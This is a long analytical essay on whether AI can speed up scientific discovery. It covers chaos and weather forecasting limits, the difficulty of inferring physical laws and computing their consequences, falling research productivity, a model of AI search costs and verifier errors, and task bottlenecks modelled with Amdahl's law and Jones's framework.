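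Forecasters commonly call a forecast useful as long as its predicted departures from normal weather have a correlation of at least 0.6 with the actual ones. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained an AI model whose forecasts were useful for 9.1 days by that standard. That is five or six days short of the 15-day horizon, and forecasters cannot gain all of those days without much better starting data.

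The AI advantage is less clear at longer lead times. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) found that a physics-based ensemble coupled to an ocean model had the highest skill in weeks three and four. The ocean model probably helped because the ocean changes slowly. But the test compared the ensemble's average with two older AI models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, and averaging many forecasts improves the score by itself.

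### Is the two-week horizon real?

Vonich and Hakim tested how far ahead weather can be forecast. They ran GraphCast, a Google DeepMind model, from 732 starting times in 2020 and compared each forecast with what had happened. They then used the known outcomes to calculate small changes to the starting data that would reduce the error, and repeated this many times. The changes were about as large as ordinary measurement errors, yet they cut the ten-day error by 86% on average. In 61 longer runs, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

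Forecasters could not have used this method, because it requires data on the weather being forecast. But Vonich and Hakim argued that it showed that there are starting conditions from which a month-long forecast would work. If they are right, the atmosphere is more predictable than Lorenz thought, at least on large scales.

The study's own results already gave reason for doubt. The adjusted starting data reduced GraphCast's error at day four by 62%, but reduced the error of Pangu-Weather, a different AI model, by only 21%. Some of the adjustments were apparently compensating for GraphCast's faults.

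A follow-up by the same researchers, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), gives more reason for doubt. They left the starting data alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, again using the known outcome. Changing the model through about 90,000 adjustable numbers, roughly 0.25% of its size, also cut the ten-day error by 86%, and using just 1,536 numbers cut it by 71%. Since either kind of adjustment works, the improvement from adjusting the starting data cannot show that those data were the problem.

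Vonich and Hakim next accepted a change to the starting data only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. The adjusted data reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Some of the original gain therefore probably came from correcting real errors in the data, but most of it was specific to one model. They now say they are less certain that the 30-day result shows a longer horizon, because they cannot clearly separate genuine corrections from fitting to one known outcome.

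AI weather models are also poorly suited to measuring how far ahead weather can be predicted, because they lack the fast growth of small errors that is thought to set that limit. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found that four probabilistic AI models had difficulty reproducing this growth, but it tested only one starting date. Vonich and Hakim had earlier suggested that small errors might have little effect on large weather systems in the real atmosphere too.

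Hassanzadeh and colleagues trace the missing butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast motions. They tested this on simple equations with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A network trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, forecast them well but showed no butterfly effect. A network trained on the full data showed rapid error growth much like the butterfly effect, but its forecasts of the slow variables were about seven times worse. Results were similar for real weather models. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances 24 hours at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the hourly version showed faster error growth and was useful for only 2.0 days. Accumulated errors may explain part of that drop, because the hourly version must run 24 times for each day of forecast.

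The two-week horizon is therefore still the best estimate, give or take several days. It is less certain than the pinball limit, but the AI experiments so far have not shown it to be wrong.

### Inferring laws from a few observations

Predictions about how much data AI needs have sometimes been badly wrong. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an old estimate that forecasting weather from past records would take about 10³⁰ years of data. The estimate assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and predict that the same weather would follow. Neural networks learn a general rule instead, and about 40 years of data have been enough.

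Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, made the much bolder claim in his 2008 story *That Alien Message* that even Einstein used his data very inefficiently. In the story, stars flicker in a code that carries a picture of about four million bits, with another picture every ten years. A human civilisation with many Einsteins works out the physics of the senders' universe from the first few pictures. Yudkowsky writes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis".

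He does accept that one bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining probability. Even under that limit, four million bits could in principle single out one hypothesis among 2^4,000,000, whereas the equations of general relativity would probably fit in a few thousand bits of computer code.

The physicist titotal objects in *could a superintelligence deduce* that most of those bits have nothing to do with gravity. Two 100-gram apples half a metre apart attract each other so weakly that each would move about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure is about ten times smaller because of an arithmetic slip.) One webcam pixel might cover a millimetre, a million times that distance, and a gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than the other apple pulls it. A longer video would mostly repeat what the first frames showed.

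Many theories also fit the fall. The ground might exert a constant force, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. Newton's explanation requires an enormous unseen mass below the picture. The video also gives no reason to prefer a force that weakens with the square of distance to one that weakens with the cube. titotal illustrates the problem with a picture of an apple and one of grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without any law of gravity.

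The spaceship example supports Yudkowsky's argument more than titotal allows. Einstein's route to general relativity began with the idea that gravity and acceleration feel the same, so a very capable reasoner might get from a falling apple to the theory as one possibility among many. But the reasoner could not have shown from the apple alone that the theory was true. That required astronomical measurements, such as the slow shift of Mercury's orbit, which differs from Newton's prediction by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) a century.

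A real AI would have far more than three frames. It could read centuries of published experiments and look for patterns that people had missed, as AlphaFold did with protein structures. Where existing data fit several theories equally well, it would still need new experiments, which take time and money.

### Calculating what known laws imply

Knowing the laws does not guarantee a useful prediction either. titotal works in computational physics, where one equation, Schrödinger's, governs the electrons in ordinary matter. Solving it directly requires storing a value for every possible arrangement of all the electrons. One unit of table salt has 28 electrons, so even a grid with only ten points along each of three dimensions would require 10⁸⁴ values, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

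Physicists therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory (DFT), tracks the overall density of electrons rather than every arrangement of them. Its simplest version often gets a material's *band gap* wrong by a factor of two. The band gap is a range of energies that electrons cannot have, and it determines the colour of an LED and the light that a solar cell absorbs. In a 2006 comparison, a more accurate method, GW, was still off by 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide.

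Greater accuracy also takes more computing time. The time needed for simple DFT grows roughly as the cube of the number of electrons, and for GW as the fourth power. If 100 electrons took a minute with DFT and 100 minutes with GW, 10,000 electrons would take about two years with DFT and 19,000 years with GW.

Machine learning has since improved both speed and accuracy. In 2025 Meta and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory released Open Molecules 2025, a collection of over 100 million DFT calculations. Models trained on it can estimate the forces in a molecule about 10,000 times faster than DFT, but they reproduce the errors in those calculations. Microsoft's Skala, from the same year, reduces DFT's errors. It is a neural network that replaces the approximate part of DFT, and it was trained on more accurate calculations that take much more computing time. Its typical error for the energy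 needed to separate small molecules into atoms is about one kilocalorie per mole, the accuracy chemists usually want, and it requires roughly as much computation as ordinary DFT.

Skala is good evidence that today's approximations are not a ceiling. Band gaps and large, complicated materials may be harder, though, because researchers can run highly accurate training calculations only for small systems. Even an exact method would need an accurate description of the material and its conditions. A real piece of silicon, for example, contains impurities, and its band gap depends partly on them and on its temperature.

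Chemists often don't need an exact answer. They can use a rough simulation to reject 90% of several thousand candidate materials, and a better one to narrow down the rest. They then make the few that remain and measure them in the laboratory.

### Controlling what one cannot predict

People can achieve many of their aims despite unpredictability. Nobody can forecast next month's weather, yet farmers grow crops and airlines fly. Heninger observes that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board, where the disks are. They catch the ball with a flipper, hold it still and aim for a ramp that they can hit reliably. He argues that this shows skill is limited among the disks, which is true, but the players still get very high scores.

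Control can also replace a long forecast with many short ones. If a magnet under the board corrected the ball's path after every bounce, each forecast would need to cover only one bounce, over which an error of a tenth of a millimetre typically grows to about half a millimetre. With continual corrections, the ball could stay among the disks indefinitely. Sometimes control doesn't even require measurement. A pendulum with two hinged arms swings chaotically, but it will stand upright if its pivot vibrates up and down fast enough.

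Chaos can reduce the energy needed to control a system, because small pushes have large effects. In the early 1980s NASA engineers used little fuel to redirect a spacecraft called ISEE-3 to a comet. They made small course changes and let the gravity of the Earth, Moon and Sun magnify the effects. They only had to predict the spacecraft's chaotic path far enough ahead to plan the next correction.

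A controller can keep a chaotic system predictable only if it has some way to push the system and can measure and correct errors faster than they grow. Nobody can do that to a hurricane, so people rely on sea walls and evacuations. If the controller stops, the system soon becomes unpredictable again.

### Which scientific aims need long-range prediction

Chaos directly blocks aims that require predicting one particular system in detail, such as the rainfall in a town on a given day next month or the positions of the planets several hundred million years from now. AI may bring predictions closer to these limits, and the extra days of weather forecasting would be valuable, but it cannot remove the limits.

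Most discoveries do not depend on such forecasts. A mathematical proof involves no measurements. A chemist looking for a better battery material needs one that behaves the same way each time, and will reject any whose performance depends on the position of a single atom. A drug trial compares average outcomes between groups, so the researchers do not have to predict how any one patient's illness will progress.

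Climate science needs the statistics of weather decades ahead rather than the weather on a particular day, so the two-week limit on weather forecasts does not rule out climate prediction. But Hassanzadeh and colleagues warn that the small-scale physics missing from AI weather models may matter more for climate than for next week's forecast. A model could therefore forecast the coming week very well and still mispredict a warmer climate.

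In other cases, technology can shorten the forecast people need. Health authorities choose the strains for a winter flu vaccine about six months early because manufacturing takes that long, and sometimes the virus changes in the meantime. An AI might predict its evolution somewhat better. A factory that could make the vaccine in two months would let them choose four months later, so they would only have to predict about two months ahead.

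## Whether each new discovery costs more than the last

A field can have plenty left to discover and still yield less each year for the same effort. Economists have measured such a decline in human research, and a 2026 mathematical model predicts a similar one for AI systems that search for results and learn from what they find. A steep enough decline would support the limits-early view even where no theorem or law of physics prevents further discovery.

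### Falling research productivity

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) provides the best-known measurements. It treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity. In the industries, products and firms studied, research productivity was falling sharply while the number of researchers rose. The main example is Moore's Law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a computer chip about every two years. Maintaining that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. If the change was spread evenly from 1971 to 2014, research productivity fell by about 6.5% a year, or by half every ten years.

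*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2022) collects similar figures from other fields. In the 1950s US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but in the 2000s they approved less than one. Between 1971 and 1991 rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60%, but growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15%.

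Not all of these figures measure how much work a discovery takes. Suppose a field has 100 useful ideas and ten researchers, each of whom finds one more every year. The stock of ideas grows by 10% in the first year, but by only 5% a year once there are 200 ideas. Research productivity in Bloom's sense has then halved, although each idea still takes the same amount of work.

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, use a standard equation that separates the possibilities:

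new ideas per year = A^φ × Z

Here A is the stock of existing ideas and Z is the total research ability at work. If φ is zero, as in the example, the existing stock doesn't affect how hard it is to find new ideas. If φ is positive, old ideas help people find new ones. If φ is negative, people have already found the easy ideas, and each new one takes more research than the last.

Moore's Law is a case of positive φ. Chip density doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about three-million-fold, while research effort grew 18-fold. If A is chip density, φ is about 0.8. Each doubling took more researchers than the one before, but it added as many transistors as all the earlier doublings together.

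The drug figures are better evidence of rising costs, because they count whole drugs. Part of the increase, though, is the cost of verification. Before 1962, US law did not require companies to prove that a new drug works.

### Why human research slowed down

The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, attributes part of the decline to the growth of knowledge, because each generation has to learn more before it can add anything. Inventors respond by studying longer and specialising more narrowly, so each can do less alone. According to the abstract in Organizations and Markets' *Ben Jones on the Burden of Knowledge* (2009), data on a large number of inventors show that age at first invention, specialisation and teamwork have all increased. In a 2005 version of the paper, Jones used the same burden to explain why doctorates were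 taking longer.

Ekerdt and Wu point to a different cause, which is that the average researcher became less talented as more people entered research. The share of US workers in research has tripled since the 1960s, largely because many more people go to college. They estimate that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017.

Ekerdt and Wu infer ability mainly from pay. Researchers who left for other work had been earning less than those who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of a research career were less able than the average researcher. Pay is only a rough measure of scientific talent, but test scores support the same conclusion. In a 2026 appendix to their paper, Ekerdt and Wu compare two groups of Americans from surveys that began in 1979 and 1997. Scientists and engineers in the later group had lower and more varied scores on an aptitude test, while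 other workers' scores did not change in this way.

Part of the decline in research productivity comes from a fall in researchers' average ability, and that part will stop when research stops taking a growing share of the workforce. Earlier forecasts treated the whole decline as permanent. Correcting them nearly doubles the long-run growth predicted by a broad class of economic models, and adds half a percentage point a year in one well-known model. But if average ability halved, that explains only a twofold fall in productivity. If chip researchers' ability fell in line with the national average, their productivity still fell about ninefold for other reasons.

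Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, doubt that ideas are getting scarcer. They tracked the patents of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research input rose. Productivity still grew faster at firms whose patenting grew faster. The decline was in the productivity growth that patents did not account for. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. If so, as EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out, large numbers of AI researchers would do less for the economy than Bloom's figures imply.

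More patents per dollar does not necessarily mean more scientific discovery per dollar, because the amount of discovery in each patent can vary. Ekerdt and Wu found that inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s collected about 42% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-authors. They caution that the later inventors may have been less experienced rather than less able, partly because of the burden of knowledge, but either explanation is consistent with less discovery in each patent.

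### Thorstad's argument about machine intelligence

Thorstad cites declining research productivity as evidence against the singularity hypothesis, which holds that AI systems able to improve themselves will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the first fish are easy to catch and the remaining ones are deeper and warier. Moore's Law is a relevant example because better chips are one of the main ways to improve AI.

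Thorstad argues that the decline comes from the problems themselves, whoever works on them, because any sensible researcher tends to make the easier discoveries first. He sees a "sliver of truth" in the view that the decline reflects the weaknesses of human researchers, since AI handles large bodies of knowledge well. Even a mild decline adds up over many rounds of self-improvement. If each round takes 10% more effort than the one before, the fiftieth takes over 100 times as much as the first.

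However, a self-improving AI would also increase the supply of research effort. Chips needed 18 times the research effort to become three million times denser. If AI systems had done that research and their number had grown in proportion to chip density, there would have been far more researchers than needed. In Ekerdt and Wu's equation, if Z grows in proportion to A, the growth rate is proportional to A^φ, so growth speeds up if φ is positive and slows down if φ is negative.

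That calculation is idealised, because adding researchers does not by itself add chip factories or experiments. Thorstad lists such bottlenecks as a separate reason for doubt. But his evidence on research productivity is weaker than it looks, because his best example has a positive φ.

He is also arguing against a much more extreme claim than the gains-first view. He accepts that falling productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A cure for a common cancer might require only that kind of research.

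### A model of AI search

Evidence about human researchers may not carry over to AI, which searches differently. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, model an AI system that learns from its own verified results. The system repeats four steps:

1. It generates a batch of candidates, such as proofs or molecules. Each possible candidate has some probability of appearing.
2. A verifier accepts or rejects each candidate. It may reject some valid ones and accept some invalid ones.
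3. The system adds the accepted candidates to its store.
4. Retraining on the store changes the model, and with it the probabilities for the next batch.

If the number of valid results is finite, the loop will eventually find all of them under four conditions. It must never lose a result it has found, and every result it has not found must keep a sufficient chance of appearing. The verifier must have at least some minimum chance of accepting each valid result and must never accept an invalid one.

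"Eventually" could still mean an impractically long time. The number of attempts needed depends on how quickly the results become rarer. Avestimehr and colleagues assume that if you rank the valid results from most to least likely, the jth result has probability proportional to 1/j^α, with α greater than 1. After S attempts, the system will typically have found the results whose probability is above roughly 1/S, and there are about S^(1/α) of those. So making D discoveries takes a number of attempts proportional to D^α.

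If α = 2, the total cost grows with the square of the number of discoveries, so ten times as many discoveries cost 100 times as much. If the first 100 cost $1 million, or $10,000 each, the first 1,000 will cost $100 million, and the additional 900 will cost an average of $110,000 each. Discoveries never run out in this model, but each additional million dollars buys fewer of them.

The resources needed for more discoveries grow much more slowly when α is smaller. At 1.05, ten times as many discoveries require only about 11 times the resources. Avestimehr and colleagues use 2 to illustrate elementary mathematics, 1.2 for research mathematics and 1.05 for open problems, but they describe these values as heuristic placeholders. A laboratory could estimate α by running one system on a large collection of unsolved problems. If ten times as many attempts produced about three times as many solutions,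 α would be close to 2.

### Getting stuck on early finds

Retraining a model on its past successes can stop it from finding anything else. Suppose a model can produce only two valid results, A and B, makes one attempt per round, and happens to find A first. It is retrained after each round, and each retraining doubles the odds of A relative to B. The chance of producing B is then 1/3 in the next round, followed by 1/5, 1/9, 1/17 and so on. These chances shrink so fast that the model has about a 42% chance of never producing B. Without retraining, it would probably have found B within a few attempts.

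The remedy is to anchor every retraining to something fixed, such as the original model or its original training data. The anchor pulls the odds part of the way back each time. If the anchor has the same weight as the current model in the example, the odds of A never exceed two to one, so B keeps at least a one-in-three chance in every round and the model is certain to find it eventually.

Anchoring preserves only what the original model could produce. A result it had no chance of producing remains impossible, and one it had a minute chance of producing may be out of reach in practice. Avestimehr and colleagues think human experts are especially useful in these cases. If a mathematician's hint raises the share of candidates that are new and valid from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model predicts that discoveries will come a thousand times as often.

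### How errors can swamp discoveries

An imperfect verifier becomes more of a problem as valid results become rarer. Suppose one candidate in a million is new and valid, and nearly all the others are wrong. A verifier with a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, which is better than most laboratory tests, will accept about 100 errors per million candidates along with the one discovery.

The same verifier would have worked well earlier in the search. When one candidate in a hundred was new and valid, a million candidates would have contained 10,000 discoveries, and the verifier would again have let through about 100 errors. The same error rate does more harm once the easy results have been found, which Avestimehr and colleagues call a contamination trap. In the harder case, keeping errors to a tenth of accepted results would require a false-positive rate of about 1 in 9 million. Retraining can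 make this worse, since a false result in the store may lead the model to produce more like it.

Further testing can remove most of these errors, though. A second test has to cover only the 101 accepted candidates, so it can be slow and expensive. If it wrongly passes 1 in 100 false candidates, about one error will remain beside the discovery, and a third test may remove that. Drug researchers already work this way, with a cheap first screen and more careful tests for whatever passes it. This fails if the tests share a flaw, such as a contaminated chemical sample that could give the same false result every time. The model does not cover such correlated errors.

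Mathematicians can avoid false positives almost completely by checking proofs in Lean, a proof assistant. Lean accepts no invalid proofs, so a false positive can occur only if someone states the theorem incorrectly.

### How far to trust the cost law

The cost law is a theorem, and one of its assumptions is that the difficulty of the results stays roughly the same throughout the search. Anchoring guarantees this by keeping each result's probability within a fixed factor of its starting value. That factor prevents lock-in, but it also limits how much the model can learn. If training raised a system's chance of finding a certain proof from one in a billion to one in ten, the factor would have to be at least 100 million. The law would still hold, but its predictions would be too loose to be useful for planning.

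Discoveries can also make other discoveries easier. For instance, a faster way to multiply matrices automatically gives, at least in theory, a faster way to check whether a large network contains three points that are all linked to one another. When an AI company trains a better base model, every probability can change at once. The cost law therefore describes repeated searches with one generation of model better than it describes progress over several generations.

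The model also fixes in advance the set of results the system could find. That set can be infinite, so this is a milder assumption than a limited supply of discoveries. But Avestimehr and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out new measurements and new ways of framing a problem. Genome sequencing, for example, gave biologists millions of questions that nobody could have investigated before. A field that keeps inventing such techniques may never get far into the part of its curve where each discovery takes far more resources.

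The shape of the curve is also a guess. If a field contained 10,000 equally likely results, the first 5,000 would take only about 6,900 attempts, and the attempts needed for each new result would climb steeply only near the end. If instead each result were half as likely as the one before it, ten more discoveries would take about 1,000 times as many attempts. The power law lies between these cases, and nobody has shown that it fits any particular science.

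Finally, the law counts every valid result as one discovery. A system could produce any number of new and correct but trivial theorems, and a single late discovery could matter more than all the earlier ones. An increase in the resources needed per result would support the limits-early view only if the results people want are among the rare ones. That seems likely for famous open problems, which many people have tried and failed to solve, but less likely for fields that few people have studied.

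### Cheaper researchers and cheaper attempts

Those who emphasise AI's practical gains reply that it can reduce the cost of research faster than the problems get harder. Smith argues in Noahpinion that AI removes the burden of knowledge because it can absorb a whole literature almost at once and show human scientists where the frontier is. He cites an OpenAI project on brain disease in which thousands of agents examined data on mouse brain cells. Each agent took one disrupted gene, analysed how the cells responded, searched the literature and proposed an explanation. The team estimated that comparable human work, done one gene disruption at a time, would have taken months to a year.

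The agents reproduced findings from human analyses and suggested new leads. This is good evidence that AI can do the reading, but weaker evidence about the cost of discovery, because researchers still have to test the leads by experiment.

Lifting the burden of knowledge would also raise research productivity only once, after which it could start falling again. If it kept falling by 6.5% a year, as it did for chips, the decline would cancel a doubling in about ten years. A thousandfold gain would last about a century, which is long enough for most practical purposes.

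Falling computing prices can offset rising search costs. Suppose that α is 2, a laboratory spends the same amount every year, and the price of an attempt halves annually. The number of attempts then doubles every year, and the total number of discoveries doubles about every two years. Over those two years, the attempts needed for each new discovery also double, but each attempt costs a quarter as much, so a discovery costs half what it did. More generally, Avestimehr and colleagues show that exponential growth in computing can sustain exponential growth in discoveries, at the growth rate of computing divided by α.

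The price of a given level of AI capability has been falling quickly, so this scenario is plausible. But it lowers only the cost of generating candidates. If a candidate molecule costs $1 to generate and $99 to test in a laboratory, free computing would save just 1%. A mathematician who uses Lean benefits much more, because computers also check the proofs.

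## How unautomated steps cap the speed of research

A slow unautomated step limits how much time AI can save, and an expensive one limits the savings in money. Computer engineers call the limit on time Amdahl's law, and a 2025 economic model extends it to a whole research budget. In that model, it soon matters more how many research tasks an AI can do than how well it does them.

### Amdahl's law

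In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors would speed up programs less than people hoped, because some steps have to wait for others. If a fraction p of the total time goes on steps that become s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

times faster. However large s is, the result never exceeds 1/(1 − p).

In a hypothetical 60-month biomedical project, researchers spend 3 months reading and forming hypotheses, 15 months waiting for a grant, and 42 months on experiments, approvals and publication. An AI that does the reading and thinking 100 times faster would cut the 3 months to about a day, but the project would still take just over 57 months. A funding agency that decided in one month instead of 15 would save almost five times as much time.

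In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Blekhman uses the same 5% share for reading and hypotheses, as an illustration rather than a measurement. Blekhman puts the wait for a grant at 12 to 18 months. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and revising papers for journals can take years. If a project spent half its time analysing existing data, using AI for that analysis could at best double the project's speed.

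Amdahl's law limits how quickly one project can finish, but it doesn't limit how many projects can run at once. A laboratory that saves money on analysis can spend it on more technicians or experiments, so a fuller calculation has to include the budget.

### A model of research tasks

Benjamin Jones, the economist who described the burden of knowledge, supplies that calculation. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, treats research as a large set of tasks, from choosing a question to running a centrifuge. People can do all of them and machines can do some. "Machines" here means AI and every other kind of research equipment, including microscopes and particle accelerators. Three quantities determine how much better machines speed up progress:

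- γ is the share of tasks that machines do.
- M is the average productivity of machines at those tasks.
- θ describes how badly a slow task holds back the rest. The lower it is, the stronger the bottlenecks.

The value of θ determines which kind of average is used to combine the outputs of separate tasks into overall progress. Suppose research consists of two equally important tasks, each with an output of 1, and AI raises the output of one task to a million. If θ = 1, progress is the ordinary average, about 500,000. If θ = 0, it is the geometric mean, which is 1,000. If θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, which is just under 2 and would stay below 2 however good the AI became. Amdahl's law uses the harmonic mean, so it gives the same limit for a project whose time is split evenly between two tasks.

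### The cap on unlimited machines

When θ = −1, tasks behave like consecutive stages of a project. If a laboratory spends e on a stage of difficulty c, the stage takes time c/e. The laboratory finishes soonest if it spends on each stage in proportion to √c. Each stage's share of the total time then equals its share of the budget.

Jones assumes that machines account for a third of research spending, because official US and OECD figures put labour's share at about two-thirds. Machine tasks therefore also account for a third of the time. Now suppose machines become infinitely productive, so that their tasks take no time and no money:

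1. The project loses a third of its duration, which makes it 1.5 times faster.
2. The laboratory moves the freed third of its budget to human tasks. Spending on them rises by half, which makes them 1.5 times faster too.

Progress therefore speeds up by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 times. In general, if a share s of spending goes to machines, the speedup is capped at 1/(1 − s)².

Even this cap is too high, because a more intelligent AI does not make an electron microscope or a laboratory building more productive. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, it accounts for a sixth of spending, and the cap falls to (6/5)² = 1.44.

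The second step in the calculation also assumes that money can speed up the remaining tasks. More technicians can prepare samples faster, but they cannot shorten a mouse's three-week pregnancy. Where extra money doesn't help, the caps are 1.5 and 1.2, as given by Amdahl's law.

A gain of 44% would still matter if it lasted. Jones points out that productivity growth of 1.8% a year was enough to transform living standards after the Industrial Revolution. At that rate an economy grows about 15-fold in 150 years. At 2.6%, which is 44% faster, it grows about 47-fold. But if discoveries get harder as they accumulate, as the evidence on research productivity suggests for some fields, part of the acceleration will fade.

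### When AI takes over human tasks

The cap rises steeply as AI takes over tasks that people do now. If AI takes over 25% of them, the tasks left to people shrink from two-thirds of the original total to a half, and the cap is 1/(1/2)² = 4. If AI takes over 90% of them, a fifteenth of the original total is left, and the cap is 15² = 225.

The table gives Jones's limits for θ = −1, and combines them with his point about equipment that AI does not improve.

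| Human tasks AI takes over | Cap if every machine task becomes unlimited | Cap if half of the original machine tasks do not improve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.25 | 1.44 |
| 25% | 4 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 9 | 4 |
| 75% | 36 | 9 |
| 90% | 225 | 18 |
| All | No cap | 36 |

The figure of 225 depends on telescopes, centrifuges and buildings becoming unlimited along with the AI. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, even replacing every human researcher with a superintelligence speeds up research at most 36-fold.

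Real machines would also have finite abilities. If machines start out doing half of all tasks, then become 100 times more productive and take over 90% of the human tasks, progress speeds up about 59 times. Automation without any improvement in the machines speeds up progress only if they are more cost-effective than the people they replace. In Jones's example, machines do half the tasks for a third of the money, which makes them four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over all the other tasks at the same advantage, progress would be 2.25 times faster.

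We can use these numbers to test Amodei's forecast of a tenfold acceleration in biology. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about 53% of biologists' tasks to reach that speed, however intelligent it is. If half of the machine tasks do not improve, it would have to take over about 78%. Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would therefore fall well short of a tenfold acceleration if it could do only a third of the work.

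### How strong are the bottlenecks?

All these caps depend on θ. If θ were −0.5, the cap of 2.25 would rise to 3.4 and the cap of 225 to 3,375. If θ were −2, the same two caps would fall to 1.8 and 58. If θ were zero or higher, there would be no cap.

The value of −1 comes from a 2019 study of human teams, in which Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones examined 24 million scientific papers and 3.9 million US patents. They scored researchers by the citations their work received, then tested which kind of average of team members' scores best predicted the citations to their joint work. A team with scores of 10 and 40 has an ordinary average of 25 but a harmonic mean of 16. The harmonic mean (θ = −1) fitted the median field well, and θ was below zero in all of the hundreds of fields studied. On average, a team's results depended more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones.

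Jones acknowledges that the study varied the people and not the machines, but thinks the same principles apply. The number may not carry over to machines, however. A highly cited professor may put less effort into a paper with a student, or give the student a less promising project. The paper would then get few citations even if the student's work did not limit its quality. The study also covers only the range of ability found among people, whereas the caps concern machines that are millions of times better. Finally, a strong scientist with a full schedule cannot take on a weak colleague's job, but another copy of an AI could. Jones's model would treat this as more automation, so the cap would rise even if θ stayed at −1.

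Some evidence from manufacturing, rather than research, does compare people with machines. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, an essay from a research group that tracks AI trends, cites an estimate of how easily US manufacturers substitute equipment for labour. The estimated elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a θ of about −0.4, which would raise the cap in Jones's first example from 2.25 to 3.9.

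Jones also argues from experience that inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate. He thinks this "strongly points at low θ". The example does rule out a θ near 1, but it is weaker evidence than he suggests. If calculation took 5% of economists' spending before computers made it a million times cheaper, progress would have sped up by 11% if θ were −1 and doubled if θ were zero. Nobody can measure progress in economics well enough to tell which happened.

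Strong bottlenecks also make test scores misleading. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, and an AI matches a person at nine of them but produces only a tenth of a person's output at the other. Its ordinary average is 91%, but its harmonic mean is 53%. Jones proposes that designers of AI tests list every task in a research project and measure people and AI at each one. They would then vary the inputs to estimate θ directly, which would be a better guide than citations.

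### Pure mathematics and drug development

Jones expects superintelligence to greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics, where nearly every task is thinking, but perhaps only modestly in drug development. He gives no figures for either field, but hypothetical figures can illustrate how much the gains could differ.

If people account for 95% of spending in mathematics and AI takes over 99% of their tasks, the speedup is capped at about 11,000 times, which is too high to matter. In drug development, suppose reading, design and analysis take 20% of both time and money, while experiments on cells, animals and patients take the rest. Unlimited AI for that 20% would speed up progress by at most 1.56 times, or 1.25 times if money could not shorten the experiments. Jones gives the example of AlphaFold, which made predicting a protein's structure vastly faster, but that is one task among many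 in finding a drug.

How much AI can speed up mathematics depends on whether we measure conjectures settled or mathematicians' understanding. AI can now do almost all the work of settling conjectures, because it finds proofs and Lean checks them, but people have to read the proofs to understand them. If reading already took a fifth of mathematicians' time, Amdahl's law would limit the gain in understanding to a factor of five unless AI also made proofs easier to read.

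The drug calculation also leaves out the success rate. About nine in ten drug candidates that enter clinical trials fail. If better design raised the success rate from 10% to 20%, the same number of trials would produce twice as many drugs, even if no step became faster.

### Fewer experiments instead of faster ones

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2025), in *AI in Science*, build a model around this kind of gain. In their example, a team is looking for a small molecule that binds to a malfunctioning protein. If one molecule in 10,000 works and the team picks at random, it can expect to run thousands of tests. An AI trained on molecules and proteins can suggest likely candidates. If each suggestion has a 1% chance of working, the team needs about 100 tests on average.

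Their formula for scientific productivity multiplies four factors: the chance of finding a good question, the chance of finding an idea that might answer it, the chance that a test succeeds, and the number of tests each scientist can run. Because the factors multiply, combining an AI that makes success 100 times more likely with a robot that runs ten times as many tests makes research 1,000 times more productive. Multiplying the factors corresponds to θ = 0 in Jones's terms.

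Better choices of what to test can reduce the amount of testing needed, which a simple use of Amdahl's law ignores. Suppose a team spends 5 weeks choosing candidates and 95 weeks testing 19 of them in turn, at 5 weeks each. If AI makes the choosing instantaneous, the project still takes 95 weeks. If AI also chooses so well that the fourth candidate works, the project takes 20 weeks. Choosing's 5% share of the original time therefore badly understates how much good choices are worth.

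But a product with no cap overstates the gain, since no test can have a success rate above 100%. Once the AI's first suggestion always works, the project takes 5 weeks, and more intelligence saves no more time. The gain is also small in projects where most experiments already succeed, or where the laboratory would have tested all the candidates at once.

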